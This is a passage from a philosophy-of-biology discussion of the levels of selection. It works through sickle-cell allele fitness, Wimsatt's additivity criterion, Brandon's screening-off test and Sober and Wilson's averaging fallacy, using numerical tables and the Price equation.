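The philosopher Lewis Creary defended component forces by separating laws about influences, such as gravity, from laws about how influences combine. Cartwright thought this plausible for mechanics, where forces always add in the same way, but objected that many other fields have no general law of combination. In genetics, for example, we can't calculate what two copies of S do together from what one copy does next to an A.

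Philosophers still disagree about whether component forces, net forces or both are real. The question about alleles doesn't depend on the answer, because a net force isn't an average. It combines forces that act on the same ball at the same time, and the ball accelerates in its direction. The fitness of S at the sickle-cell equilibrium, 0.87, is an average over copies in different children, each with a fitness of either 1 or 0.2. It is more like the average movement of balls on a table when some are pushed north and the rest are pushed west. The average is north-west, even though no ball moves in that direction.

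This helps the critics, since even Cartwright's view of forces gives no reason to think that an average fitness acts on any individual. But it doesn't make the average useless or non-causal in Dupré's sense. The average movement of the balls still results from the pushes, and someone who wants to know where the balls' centre of mass will go needs that average.

### When the mix changes

An average effect predicts reliably as long as the contexts keep their present frequencies, but an allele's own spread often changes them. The table compares two forecasts that start with S at 1 per cent and use the earlier genotype fitnesses of 0.85, 1 and 0.2. One keeps the initial allelic fitnesses of 0.852 and 0.992, and the other recalculates them every generation.

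| Generations | Frequency of S with fixed allelic fitnesses | Frequency of S with recalculated fitnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 95% | 16% |

The fixed average is almost exactly right at first and hopeless after 50 generations.

A defender can accept this limit and still think that the average measures selection correctly. Grafen (2018) takes this view of Fisher's average effects in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. He fits a straight line to this year's genotype fitnesses and applies it to next year's genotype frequencies. He regards the predicted change in mean fitness as the part due to natural selection, but stresses that it describes selection only under current circumstances. With S at 50 per cent, the line predicts a rise in mean fitness of 0.069, while the genotype fitnesses give 0.058. Grafen would attribute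 the difference to the way alleles combine.

One of his reasons is that a measure of selection should be zero when all genotypes are equally fit. Under self-fertilisation, for example, average height can change without selection because heterozygotes become rarer. His measure meets this requirement, but like the comparison of allelic fitnesses, it is also zero at the sickle-cell equilibrium, where selection continues.

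Genotype fitnesses have the same kind of limit because they are averages over exposure to malaria. The right-hand column of the table would also be wrong if a control programme got rid of the mosquitoes. To predict what happens after a change, a biologist needs separate effects for the contexts whose frequencies have changed. These contexts are partner alleles while S is spreading and exposure to malaria once the mosquitoes have gone.

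## Testing for additive effects: Wimsatt's criterion

Wimsatt, who introduced the charge of genetic bookkeeping, also proposed a test for which level selection acts on. By this test, genes are the unit of selection if each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness whatever other genes accompany it. If the amount depends on the other genes, a biologist should look for differences in fitness that don't depend on context among larger units, such as genotypes or groups.

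Under Wimsatt's criterion, an entity is a unit of selection if entities at its level have heritable, context-independent differences in fitness that do not already appear as context-independent at a lower level. Lloyd (1986) put this in statistical terms in *Evaluation of Evidence in Group Selection Debates*. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average, and its additive component is the part that one can account for by summing separate contributions. On Lloyd's version, a type of entity is a unit of selection if the variance in fitness at its level has an additive component that isn't additive at any lower level.

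Lloyd also applied the criterion to one component of fitness at a time and allowed for several units of selection in the same population. This suits the mouse *t* allele, since a biologist can examine sperm production, male fertility and group extinction separately.

### Why sums matter

In 1970 Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection: entities must vary, the variants must differ in fitness, and the differences must be heritable. Wimsatt noticed that things made up of units of selection can meet these conditions too. Suppose that one wood contains mostly dark moths and another mostly pale ones, and that the dark population grows faster. The two populations differ in color and growth rate, and they pass these differences on. But if a dark moth does equally well in either wood, a population's growth is only the sum of its moths' contributions. Wimsatt calls the supposed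 higher-level force in such a case "merely a summative redescription of lower level forces, not a new force" (quoted in Mayo and Gilinsky 1987, *Models of Group Selection*).

Wimsatt uses the same idea throughout his later work on when a whole is "nothing but" its parts. Wimsatt (2006), *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives the example of an electronic oscillator, made by connecting an inductor, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source. None of the parts oscillates alone, so the oscillation depends on how they are connected, but the circuit's weight is the same however they are connected.

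Wimsatt's other reason came from Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Grafen (2020) states the theorem in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*: natural selection by itself raises mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive variance. Non-additive variance doesn't contribute to that change. Wimsatt therefore treated additivity as another form of Lewontin's third condition, that differences in fitness be heritable.

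### Splitting the variance for the sickle allele

A biologist can split the variance in fitness at one locus by regressing fitness on the number of copies of S, with each genotype weighted by its frequency. This is the regression line that defines Fisher's average effect. The variance of the line's predictions is the additive variance, and the rest of the variance at the locus is non-additive.

Under random mating, the slope is the difference between the two allelic fitnesses, w(S) − w(A). With p and q as the frequencies of A and S, the two parts are

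additive variance = 2pq × (w(S) − w(A))²

non-additive variance = (2pq × d)²,

where d is the height of the heterozygote's fitness above the midpoint between the two homozygotes. If AA, AS and SS have fitnesses of 0.85, 1 and 0.2, the midpoint is 0.525 and d is 0.475.

When S is at 1 per cent, the slope is 0.1405 and 2pq is 0.0198. The additive variance is 0.00039 and the non-additive variance is 0.00009, so about 82 per cent of the total is additive. The table gives the results at other frequencies.

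| Frequency of S | Additive variance | Non-additive variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 82% |
| 5% | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 33% |
| 15.8% (equilibrium) | 0 | 0.0160 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.0528 | 0.0564 | 48% |
| 90% | 0.0895 | 0.0073 | 92% |

The three genotype fitnesses are the same in every row. In the first row the line fits well because nearly everyone is AA or AS, and a line can be drawn through any two points. It predicts a fitness of 1.13 for SS, whose actual fitness is 0.2, but only one newborn in 10,000 is SS. At equilibrium the best-fitting line is flat. If the fitnesses were 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the points would lie on a line and the additive share would be 100 per cent at every frequency.

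On Lloyd's version, the genotype is a unit of selection in every row, because some of the variance is additive only when whole genotypes are the units. The gene is also a unit, except at equilibrium, because the additive variance is zero only when w(S) equals w(A). A gene therefore counts as a unit whenever its average fitness differs from its rival's. This is an odd result for a criterion that came from a critic of genic selection, since the critics called that measure of selection bookkeeping.

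One could require instead that most of the variance be additive at the gene's level. The gene would then qualify as a unit of selection when S is at 1 per cent, fail at 5 per cent and qualify again at 90 per cent, where S is strongly disfavoured. Selection itself would also change whether the gene qualifies. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Additivity and the Units of Selection*, describes evolution as continuing until no additive variance is left. A population that started with a little S would therefore move from the first row of the table to the third, where genes would no longer be units of selection, even though malaria and anaemia would still be killing children. *The Selection of Alleles and the Additivity of Variance* (1994) is more broadly sceptical about using variances in theoretical population genetics.

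Taking one component of fitness at a time explains the zero in the table at equilibrium. Suppose, for simplicity, that one or two copies of S protect equally well against malaria. Survival of malaria is then 0.85 for AA and 1 for the other genotypes, and survival of anaemia is 0.2 for SS and 1 for the others. At equilibrium, the average effect of S is +0.126 on the first component and −0.126 on the second. Both components therefore have additive variance, and the zero is the sum of these opposite effects. The drawback is that the answer now depends on how finely one divides fitness.

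### Variances and causes

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 paper about human heredity, Lewontin argued that we can't generally divide responsibility between causes that interact. If two men each lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly say how much of the wall each man built.

Splitting the variance produces percentages in such cases, but they describe a population. *Diversity and its causes*, a later review of Lewontin's work, quotes the 1974 paper's statement that the split depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments" in the population sampled. The review adds that no distribution is the obvious standard. A researcher could give all genotypes and environments equal weight or use the proportions that history happened to produce.

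Geneticists have had the same argument about gene action, or what alleles do in combination. Hill, Goddard and Visscher argued in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* that most genetic variance in these traits is additive. Others took results of this kind to mean that interactions between genes are unimportant. Huang and Mackay (2016) reply in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* that this inference is mistaken, because interactions between genes also contribute to additive variance.

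Suppose an organism has one copy of each chromosome, and two unlinked genes together raise its fitness from 1 to 1.1 but have no effect separately. If each gene is in 10 per cent of the population, 18 per cent of the variance in fitness is additive. If each is in 90 per cent, 95 per cent is additive, because each gene almost always occurs with the other and so nearly always raises fitness by the same amount. Someone who looked only at the variance in the second population would conclude that the genes act almost independently, even though neither has an effect alone.

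Huang and Mackay also found that the additive part is usually large because the method fits the straight line first and assigns only the remaining variance to dominance and interaction. They demonstrated this by reversing the order, with an alternative measure that first sorts people by whether they have at least one copy of an allele, as if the allele were fully dominant, and then allows for the number of copies. When the sickle allele is at 1 per cent, this sorting accounts for 87 per cent of the variance in fitness, slightly more than the straight line does. At equilibrium it accounts for 9 per cent, and the straight line accounts for none.

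Huang and Mackay then tried the method on the heights of 5,497 unrelated people. The dominance measure, and another that paired genetic variants at random as if each pair interacted, both gave higher estimates than the usual additive measure. By the reasoning they were criticising, this would make additive effects unimportant. They built the two measures to show that a large first component is not evidence for the kind of gene action it is named after, and they don't recommend either for practical use.

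A defender of Wimsatt's criterion can accept all of this. Huang and Mackay agree that additive variance predicts resemblance between relatives and the response to selection, and Wimsatt chose it for its connection with that response. Lloyd likewise says that the analysis of variance isn't an analysis of causation. It tests whether a selection model for some level fits a real population, which is a separate question from whether a good fit reveals a cause. But the bookkeeping objection is about causes, and critics of genic selection already agreed that gene-level models can fit.

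Inferring non-additive gene action from non-additive variance is safer than inferring additive action from additive variance, because purely additive action produces only additive variance. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* measured ten traits in yeast. After 72 hours, genetic differences explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in each trait, but additive effects explained only 38 per cent (growth in a rich medium) to 76 per cent (growth with cadmium chloride). Context therefore matters for all ten traits, at least on the scale of measurement used. Additive shares of 95 per cent would not have ruled out context-dependent effects.

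### Fruit flies in different company

Sober (1980), in *Holism, Individualism, and the Units of Selection*, objected that the criterion fails to recognise ordinary selection between organisms. He used a 1954 experiment on fruit flies with different forms of one chromosome, called Arrowhead, Chiricahua and Standard. When only the first two forms were present, flies with two Arrowhead chromosomes were fitter than flies with two Chiricahua chromosomes. When Standard was present as well, the order reversed.

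Sober then imagined two cages, one with Arrowhead and Standard flies and the other with Chiricahua and Standard flies. A fly's fitness depends on its context, namely which other flies share its cage. As Sober read Wimsatt's definition, there would therefore be no selection between organisms in either cage. Yet flies in the same cage differ in fitness, and nothing acts on them as a group.

Lloyd's version avoids the most serious part of this problem because it requires only that some of the variance be additive. She also notes that Wimsatt always measured variance relative to a stated range of environments. Within one cage, the range can be narrow enough for the differences between flies to be nearly constant. But someone has to choose the range, and a wide one would bring the reversal back. Sober and Lewontin's test has the same problem, as their example of a gene with a suppressor showed.

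### Combinations that don't occur

Sober's other objection, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), concerns populations that lack the combinations the test needs. He described six groups in which everyone is the same height, one foot in the first group, two feet in the second, and so on up to six feet. Offspring resemble their parents, and the taller groups leave more descendants. Tall individuals may do better because of their own height, or because they belong to a group with a high average height. Sober and Lloyd agree that the second case is group selection. The figures would be identical in both cases, because everyone's height equals the group average. Contextual analysis, a regression that includes both individual and group traits, can't distinguish the two cases either.

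Sober concluded that one has to ask what would happen to a tall individual in a short group. When no such individual exists, the analysis of variance can't be used to find out. He suggested that a biologist could instead mix the groups or study the source of selection. For example, if predators take bites out of whole groups and prefer groups with a low average height, an individual's risk depends on its group.

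Lloyd replied that mixing the groups supplies the data the additivity test lacked. In her view, the predator story also relies on comparing similar individuals in different groups. Neither method can justify a claim about group selection without such comparisons.

Lloyd is right that mixing the groups would let the test work. But Sober objected to using the test as a definition, and that objection succeeds. Whether predators respond to groups or to individuals is a fact about the six groups before anybody mixes them, so it can't depend on an experiment that nobody has done. Lloyd's argument is about what would justify believing in group selection, not what makes it group selection.

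The difficulty also arises for genes. After many generations of self-fertilisation, a plant population contains almost no heterozygotes. If AA has a fitness of 0.85 and aa 0.2, a straight line passes through both points and all the variance is additive, whether a heterozygote would have a fitness of 1, 0.5 or 0. A plant breeder would have to cross the two types to find out the heterozygote's fitness.

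Lloyd's best example is the myxoma virus, which Australians introduced to control rabbits. The virus then became less deadly. Mosquitoes spread it by biting live rabbits, so a strain that kills its host quickly has less time to spread. Some biologists attributed the change to selection between individual viruses, and others, including Lewontin, to selection between the virus populations inside different rabbits.

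According to Lloyd, the first group assumed that the viruses in a rabbit are all alike, and the second that they are mixed. Both sides had plausible causal stories, and Sober's definition supported group selection only if Lewontin's facts were right. Lloyd proposed checking whether the viruses in each rabbit are alike or mixed. If they are mixed, biologists can run the analysis at once, and if they are alike, an experimenter may be able to mix them. This is good advice whether or not the criterion works as a definition.

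### Effects that multiply

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose each copy of a harmful allele multiplies fitness by 0.6, so that the three genotypes have fitnesses of 1, 0.6 and 0.36. These aren't evenly spaced, and when the two alleles are equally common, 3 per cent of the variance in fitness is non-additive. Their logarithms, about 0, −0.51 and −1.02, are evenly spaced. By Wimsatt's criterion, the genotype is therefore a unit of selection if we measure fitness directly but not if we take its logarithm.

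Logarithms seem right for this example because each copy has the same proportional effect. The harmful allele's average fitness is 0.6 times its rival's at every allele frequency, so few examples would better support treating the gene as the unit of selection.

Yet logarithms give a worse answer for the sickle allele. The additive variance in log fitness is zero when S is at 9 per cent, while S is still spreading. At the true equilibrium, where allele frequencies stay the same, 6 per cent of the variance in log fitness is additive. A defender who relies on Fisher's theorem has good reason to use ordinary fitness here, because it determines how allele frequencies change from one generation to the next. But the same defender must then count the genotype as a unit in the multiplicative case, so neither scale gives the natural answer in both cases.

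Changing the scale can't remove every departure from additivity. AS is fitter than both AA and SS, so no transformation that preserves the order of fitnesses can put it halfway between them. Heterozygote advantage of this kind is therefore much better evidence against simple summing than a small non-additive component.

Non-additive variance can also arise without any interaction between the traits involved, because independent chances of survival multiply. If a moth has a 60 per cent chance of escaping birds and an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving the winter, its chance of surviving both is 30 per cent. A gene that improves camouflage therefore raises overall survival more in a moth that resists cold well, even though camouflage and cold resistance don't affect each other.

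Taking logarithms would deal with the moth but not with every such case. For example, one gene might lengthen an insect's upper leg and another its lower leg, each by a fixed amount. Suppose legs of intermediate length work best, so that fitness is 1 if the insect has exactly one of these genes and 0.9 if it has both or neither. Each gene then raises fitness when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present. The genes' effects on leg length are additive, but no order-preserving transformation of fitness makes their effects on fitness additive.

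Wimsatt's defenders could answer that only the effect on fitness matters, since selection depends on total leg length and no single gene determines it. That is a reasonable account of what selection favours in the insect. But on this account, a biologist can't use non-additive variance to tell whether the parts form an organised whole like the oscillator, and being able to do so was part of the criterion's original appeal.

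### When to run the test

The split is most useful when nobody knows which genes are involved. Breeders can estimate additive variance from the resemblance between relatives and use it to predict how a herd or crop will respond to selection over the next few generations. *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS* notes that genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for variants linked to a trait, also use Fisher's method of regressing the trait on the number of copies of an allele.

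Someone who already has the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS learns little more about causes from the split. Those three numbers show that the effect of S reverses, whatever the allele frequency. To learn how genes act together, Huang and Mackay recommend locating the genes and comparing models of their effects, for example by editing particular genes in a known genetic background.

A biologist who suspects that groups or combinations of genes matter can still use the test as a first check if the relevant combinations are reasonably common. If substantial non-additive variance persists on every sensible scale, there is reason to look for the combination responsible. *The social gene* proposes a stricter rule for the next step: a combination should count as a separate element in evolution only if it has its own effect on fitness and its parts have a distinct pattern of being passed on together.

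## Testing which level screens off the others: Brandon's argument

Robert Brandon thought that biologists often confused the question Wimsatt's criterion answered with a different one. In *The Levels of Selection*, Brandon (1982) let Wimsatt's work define the question "What are the units of selection?" and asked separately at which level selection acts. To answer the second question, he used a relation between probabilities that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had applied to statistical explanation.

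### How one factor screens off another

A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but the reading tells us nothing more once we know the air pressure. If a faulty barometer reads too low, a storm is no more likely. Air pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm. In general, A screens off B from E if

P(E | A and B) = P(E | A) ≠ P(E | B).

The equation means that B makes no difference to the probability of E once we know A. The inequality means that A still makes a difference once we know B, so the relation holds in only one direction.

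Suppose a population of moths has two genotypes, D and d. Most D moths are dark and most d moths are pale, but temperature during development also affects colour. Birds catch fewer dark moths, and genotype affects survival and reproduction only through colour.

| Genotype | Colour | Moths | Moths with at least ten offspring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Dark | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| D | Pale | 20 | 4 | 20% |
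| d | Dark | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| d | Pale | 90 | 18 | 20% |

Of all D moths, 44 per cent have at least ten offspring, compared with 23 per cent of d moths, so genotype is a useful guide if we know nothing else. But a dark moth has a 50 per cent chance of having at least ten offspring whichever genotype it has. Colour therefore screens off genotype from the number of offspring. Genotype does not screen off colour, because dark moths still do better than other moths of the same genotype.

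### Selection on phenotypes

Brandon argued that phenotype screens off genotype from reproductive success whenever selection acts on organisms. He concluded that selection acts directly on phenotypes and only indirectly on genotypes and genes. Mayr had made much the same claim in 1963, but Brandon offered a test for it.

Brandon supported the claim with a thought experiment. If we change an organism's phenotype but not its genotype, its reproductive success can change, as it would if we painted a dark moth pale. If we change the genotype without changing the phenotype, the organism should leave as many offspring as before.

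Blood transfusion is a real case of the first kind of change. Mature red blood cells have no nucleus, so a transfusion changes the blood of a child with sickle-cell anaemia but not the child's genotype. Regular transfusions prevent many strokes in these children. For the other kind of change, imagine that a doctor could replace S with A only in the egg-producing cells of a woman with the genotype SS. She would still have anaemia, and her own chance of survival would be the same.

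Her children's chances of survival would improve, however. If their father is AS, half of her children would have been AS and half SS without the change. With the earlier fitnesses of 0.85 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS, 60 per cent of them would have survived to adulthood. With the change, half would be AA and half AS, and 92.5 per cent would survive. Her phenotype therefore screens off her genotype from the number of babies she has but not from the number who grow up, so Brandon's claim depends on counting offspring at birth rather than in adulthood.

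Counting organisms isn't always enough to run the test. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, describes Sober's example of a sorting toy, which contains large white marbles, small grey marbles, and a divider with holes that only the small ones fit through. Every small marble is grey, so size and colour predict equally well which marbles get through, and neither screens off the other. To find out which matters, someone would have to paint a small marble white and turn the toy again. The same problem arises for genes if every D moth is dark and every d moth is pale.

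The test also requires the right list of traits. If genotype D both made moths dark and helped them survive cold, dark D moths would leave more offspring than dark d moths, and colour would no longer screen off genotype. Biologists who studied *Gammarus minus*, a cave-dwelling crustacean, found evidence of selection for larger antennae and smaller eyes. The population's genetic structure did not support the view that phenotype screens off genotype, but the biologists still concluded that selection acted at the level of the phenotype or higher.

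A defender of Brandon can reply that such biologists have left out some relevant trait. But if "phenotype" includes everything about an organism's body, chemistry and behaviour, the test can hardly fail, because a gene can affect its carrier's survival only by changing one of these things. The claim that selection acts on phenotypes is then nearly true by definition.

### From organisms to groups

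Brandon meant the test to apply at every level. On his rule, selection acts at a level if the entities at that level differ in reproductive success and their own traits screen off the traits of entities at all other levels from that success. For a group, the relevant trait might be its size or its mix of members.

The small groups of mice that die out when all their males are sterile can illustrate screening off. Suppose each group has two males, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being sterile. Groups in which both are sterile always die out, and 10 per cent of the others die out for unrelated reasons. If we pick one male from each group, his group has a 55 per cent chance of dying out if he is sterile and a 10 per cent chance if he is fertile. But once we know whether the group has any fertile male, knowing whether this particular male is fertile doesn't change the group's chance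 of dying out, so the group's trait screens off his.

The result changes if we compare the group's trait with a list of both males' traits. The list shows whether the group has a fertile male, so it predicts extinction just as well, and neither description screens off the other. The same is true of any group trait G that a full list of the members' traits, I, determines. Adding G to I then provides no new information, so

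P(E | G and I) = P(E | I).

For G to screen off I, P(E | G & I) would have to equal P(E | G) and differ from P(E | I). This is impossible because I determines G, so P(E | G & I) equals P(E | I). A group trait can screen off the traits of a single member, but it cannot screen off a description of the members complete enough to determine it. Anyone who uses Brandon's rule to argue for group selection therefore needs to justify comparing the group with single members rather than with all of them together.

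### The bullet and the trigger

Sober and Lewontin were critics of genic selectionism, but they rejected the argument that selection acts on phenotypes and therefore can't act on genes. When a gunman shoots someone, the bullet acts on the victim more directly than the trigger does, yet pulling the trigger also causes the death. They treated causation as transitive, meaning that if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. An allele can therefore cause survival by way of the phenotype.

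We should expect screening off in a causal chain like this. Once the bullet has entered the body, the injury is the same whether the gunman pulled the trigger or dropped the gun, but if he pulled the trigger, doing so was still a cause of the injury.

Causation is not always transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker and makes her duck, and ducking saves her life, but the boulder does not save her life. An allele could have a similar history. Suppose it gives mice thin coats, so the cold keeps them in their burrows, where they are safe from owls. If the cold kills as many mice as the burrows save, the allele has no overall effect on survival, even though each step from thin coats to safety from owls causes the next.

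A biologist therefore has to compare carriers with non-carriers as well as establish each link. Researchers have done this for S and malaria and found that one copy of S protects children, so the transitivity reply works in that case. But it doesn't refute Brandon's conclusion, which was only that selection acts on genes less directly.

### Whether a nearer cause explains more

Brandon also held that a cause explains an effect better than the causes it screens off. Sober questioned this in his 1992 paper *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection*. A nearer cause isn't always the one we want to know about. For example, a jury may already know that a bullet killed the victim and need to find out who fired it.

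The moth table illustrates the case for Brandon's view. Once we know a moth's colour, learning its genotype doesn't improve our forecast of how many offspring it will have, but learning its colour does improve the forecast if we know only its genotype. Brandon and ten co-authors, including the biologist Janis Antonovics, defended his use of screening off in *Sober on Brandon on screening-off and the levels of selection* (1994). The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later doubted that screening off supports any conclusion about explanation. Brandon replied in *Discussion: Reply to Hitchcock* (1997) that differences in phenotype, not genotype, should explain differences in reproductive success, and argued that two supposed counter-examples fail.

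But whether phenotype screens off genotype depends on what we are trying to explain. Suppose that the moths reproduce without mating, pass on their genotype unchanged, and develop in the same range of temperatures as their parents. Then 80 per cent of a D moth's offspring and 10 per cent of a d moth's offspring will be dark, whatever the parent's colour, so genotype screens off the parent's colour from the offspring's colour. To explain why dark moths become more common, a biologist needs to know both which moths leave more offspring, where phenotype screens off genotype, and what the offspring inherit, where genotype screens off phenotype.

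Stopping at the phenotype is also hard to justify. If a bird eats a young moth, the moth will leave no offspring, whatever its colour. Being eaten therefore screens off colour, just as colour screens off genotype. If the nearer cause always explained more, the best explanation of the moth's failure to reproduce would be that a bird ate it, and the explanation would leave out its colour. Brandon could answer that being eaten happens to the whole moth, so selection still acts at the level of the organism. That protects his claim about levels, but it gives no reason to prefer colour to being eaten as an explanation.

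### Distance or level

In 1995 the philosopher Ron McClamrock argued that genotype and phenotype are a poor model for questions about levels. Genes help to produce an organism's traits, and those traits then affect its reproduction, so the phenotype is closer to the effect in time. A nearer cause in a chain normally screens off a more distant one. In a car, throttle position screens off pedal pressure from engine speed, and this has nothing to do with levels of organisation. The phenotype may therefore pass Brandon's test only because of its place in the chain.

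Most disputes about levels concern a whole and its parts, which exist at the same time. A group of mice doesn't come after its members, so we can't separate the two by causal distance. McClamrock wanted to keep using the screening-off test in these cases and proposed two ways of varying one level while holding the other fixed.

One can keep the property of the whole fixed and change what the whole is made of. A throttle controls the flow of air whether it is plastic or aluminium, and whether its valve turns or slides. If the engine runs at the same speed with all these throttles, control of the airflow screens off the material and the type of valve from the engine's speed. One can also keep a part as it is and change its surroundings. The same plate in a carburettor is a choke above the fuel jets, where it controls the richness of the mixture, and a throttle below them, where it controls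 how much mixture reaches the engine. Similarly, the effect of a stretch of DNA can depend on its place in the genome.

For the mice, this means checking whether a group with one fertile male does equally well whichever male it is, and whether a sterile male's group does better when the other male is fertile. These experiments show that the group's survival depends on whether it has a fertile male, not on which male is fertile. But they vary the surroundings of one mouse at a time. If the lower-level description includes both mice and their relations to each other, there is nothing left to vary, and the group's trait can't screen it off.

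### The *t* allele and the question of averages

Brandon's test gives a reasonable answer about the mouse *t* allele if we apply it to each part of the life cycle separately. Suppose a male has one copy of *t* and one normal allele, and *t* gets into 90 per cent of his sperm. However much we know about his phenotype, we can't predict how many of his offspring will inherit an allele unless we know which allele it is. His phenotype doesn't screen off the allele, so selection here acts below the level of the organism. But among males with two copies, sterility screens off genotype from number of offspring.

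It is less clear that selection in the first case acts directly on a gene. If sperm with *t* succeed because they swim better, their swimming screens off *t* from success, just as a moth's colour screens off its genotype. By Brandon's reasoning, selection would then act directly on sperm. A strict use of the test could therefore rule out even *t*, which many people cite as the best example of genic selection.

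None of this depends on whether the effect of *t* varies with context, which is the issue in the dispute about averages. We can apply the test to that dispute by comparing an allele with the genotype it belongs to. When S is at a frequency of 50 per cent, its average fitness is 0.6, but a copy of S in an AS child has a fitness of 1. If we know that the child is AS, we also know that one allele is S, so the genotype screens off the allele.

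However, the same thing happens when the effects of alleles add up. Suppose that genotypes with zero, one and two copies of a harmful allele have fitnesses of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. If the two alleles are equally common and mating is random, the harmful one has an average fitness of 0.85, but its carriers have a fitness of either 0.9 or 0.8. The genotype therefore screens off the allele, even though the allele passes both Sober and Lewontin's test and Wimsatt's. A fuller description always screens off a less complete one if the added detail matters, so AS together with a child's alpha genes screens off AS alone.

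Screening off is more useful for comparing two genes than for comparing genotype with phenotype. In the earlier hitchhiking example, organisms with allele B are equally fit with or without the neutral allele N, so B screens off N. The phenotype screens off both alleles, so comparing genotype with phenotype does not distinguish B, which raised fitness, from N, which had no effect on it.

Brandon's test is better suited to asking what selection acts on directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a question about interactors, the entities that interact as wholes with their environment, which can be anything from an allele to a species. Krupp argues that the answer matters because adaptations, like thermostats, reflect their direct causes and effects. A thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor, whatever made the room warm or cold, and its design can't be understood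 from the remote causes alone.

Krupp argues that biologists who considered only genes and final fitness couldn't distinguish altruism from spite. In a population of fixed size, a gene that spreads must reduce the success of some individuals, whether it harms them directly or helps their competitors. Yet an adaptation for feeding relatives is very different from one for poisoning strangers. To tell them apart, a biologist has to study what the animals do to each other, whether the gene involved has the same effect in every carrier or helps some and harms others.

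## Averaging fitness across groups

The term "averaging fallacy" is best known from Sober and David Sloan Wilson's *Unto Others* (1998), where the main example is altruism. In biology, an altruist is an organism that gives up some of its own offspring so that others can have more. Sober and Wilson applied the term to averaging the fitness of individual organisms, one level above genes. On their account, a biologist commits the fallacy by averaging the fitness of altruists over all the groups they live in, finding that they do better on average than selfish organisms, and concluding that selection between individuals explains their spread.

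### Altruists who lose in every group

In *The Evolution of Altruism*, Gildenhuys (2003) sets out the book's simplest case. Two groups have 100 members each, with 20 altruists in the first and 80 in the second. Without altruism, everyone would have 10 offspring. Each altruist has one fewer and gives the other 99 members of its group five more in total, shared equally. In the first group, an altruist therefore averages 10 − 1 + 5 × 19/99 = 9.96 offspring, and a selfish member averages 10 + 5 × 20/99 = 11.01.

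| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of altruists before | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 | 12.38 |
| Offspring per selfish member | 11.01 | 14.04 | 11.62 |
| Total offspring | 1,080 | 1,320 | 2,400 |
| Share of altruists after | 18.4% | 78.7% | 51.6% |

The altruists' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more altruists grows faster. The averages in the last column predict the rise correctly, since 0.5 × 12.38/12 is 0.516, but they don't show that altruists do worse than selfish individuals within each group. Sober and Wilson say that selection within groups favours selfishness, selection between groups favours altruism, and the second is stronger here.

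The result depends on how unevenly the altruists are spread. If the groups had 30 and 70 altruists, with the same costs and benefits, the altruists' share would fall from 50 to 49.5 per cent. In Sober and Wilson's model, the groups break up each generation and their members mix before forming new ones. If all the new groups had the same share of altruists, 51.6 per cent, that share would fall to about 49.4 per cent in the next generation, because only the disadvantage within groups would remain. A forecast based on the old averages would wrongly put it at 53.2 per cent.

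Sober and Wilson compared this with Simpson's paradox in university admissions. Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply to a department that accepts 30 per cent of applicants, and 10 women and 90 men apply to one that accepts 60 per cent. Neither department discriminates, but the university accepts 33 women and 57 men. Gildenhuys objects that the same kind of imbalance could occur if both departments accepted equal numbers, whereas Sober and Wilson's altruists gain only because the groups grow unequally. The cases also differ causally, because altruists make their group grow faster, whereas women don't make a department hard to get into.

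The average for altruists is misleading for a different reason from the average for the sickle allele, whose effect reverses. In both groups, altruism reduces the altruist's offspring by one, so by the uniform-effect test there is selection against it, even as it spreads. The altruists' average is favourable because they mostly live with other altruists.

Winther, Wade and Dimond (2013), in *Pluralism in evolutionary controversies*, call averaging over other genes and environments "horizontal" and averaging over levels of selection "vertical". Horizontal averaging loses information when genes interact. Vertical averaging can hide opposing processes even when all effects are additive, as in the altruist example.

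### Group fitness as bookkeeping

Gildenhuys applies the bookkeeping charge to group selection. He points out that Sober and Wilson's calculation uses the fitness of altruists and of selfish members in each group, but no value for the fitness of a group. The groups' different growth rates are only a result of the calculation. In his view, a gene for altruism has different effects in different surroundings, and there is no separate force of group selection.

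One can check this by following the benefits from a single altruist, which gives up one offspring to help others. In the first group, other altruists gain 0.96 offspring from its act and selfish members gain 4.04. In the second group, other altruists gain 3.99 and selfish members gain 1.01. After subtracting the offspring the altruist gives up, altruists as a whole lose 0.04 offspring from each act in the first group and gain 2.99 from each act in the second.

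This is a good causal account, but the group value is missing partly because of how one does the sums. Each altruist adds four offspring to its group's total, whichever members produce them. A group's output per member is therefore 10 + 4p, where p is its share of altruists. This gives 10.8 and 13.2 without calculating the output of altruists and selfish members separately. Since one can start the calculation from either individuals or groups, its order can't show which level contains the cause.

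### Two ways to separate the levels

The geneticist George Price found an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and fitness, and the other is any average difference between parents and their offspring. If offspring match their parents exactly, only the covariance remains. Price then divided it into a part within groups and a part between them. For groups of equal size,

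change = average of Cov(w, z) within each group + Cov(W, Z) between groups.

Here z is 1 for an altruist and 0 for a selfish organism, and w is an organism's fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. Z and W are the averages of z and w in a group. In the altruist example, the within-group part is −0.014 and the between-group part is +0.030, which add up to the rise of 0.016.

Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compares this split with contextual analysis, which Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought into biology from the social sciences in 1987. It fits the regression

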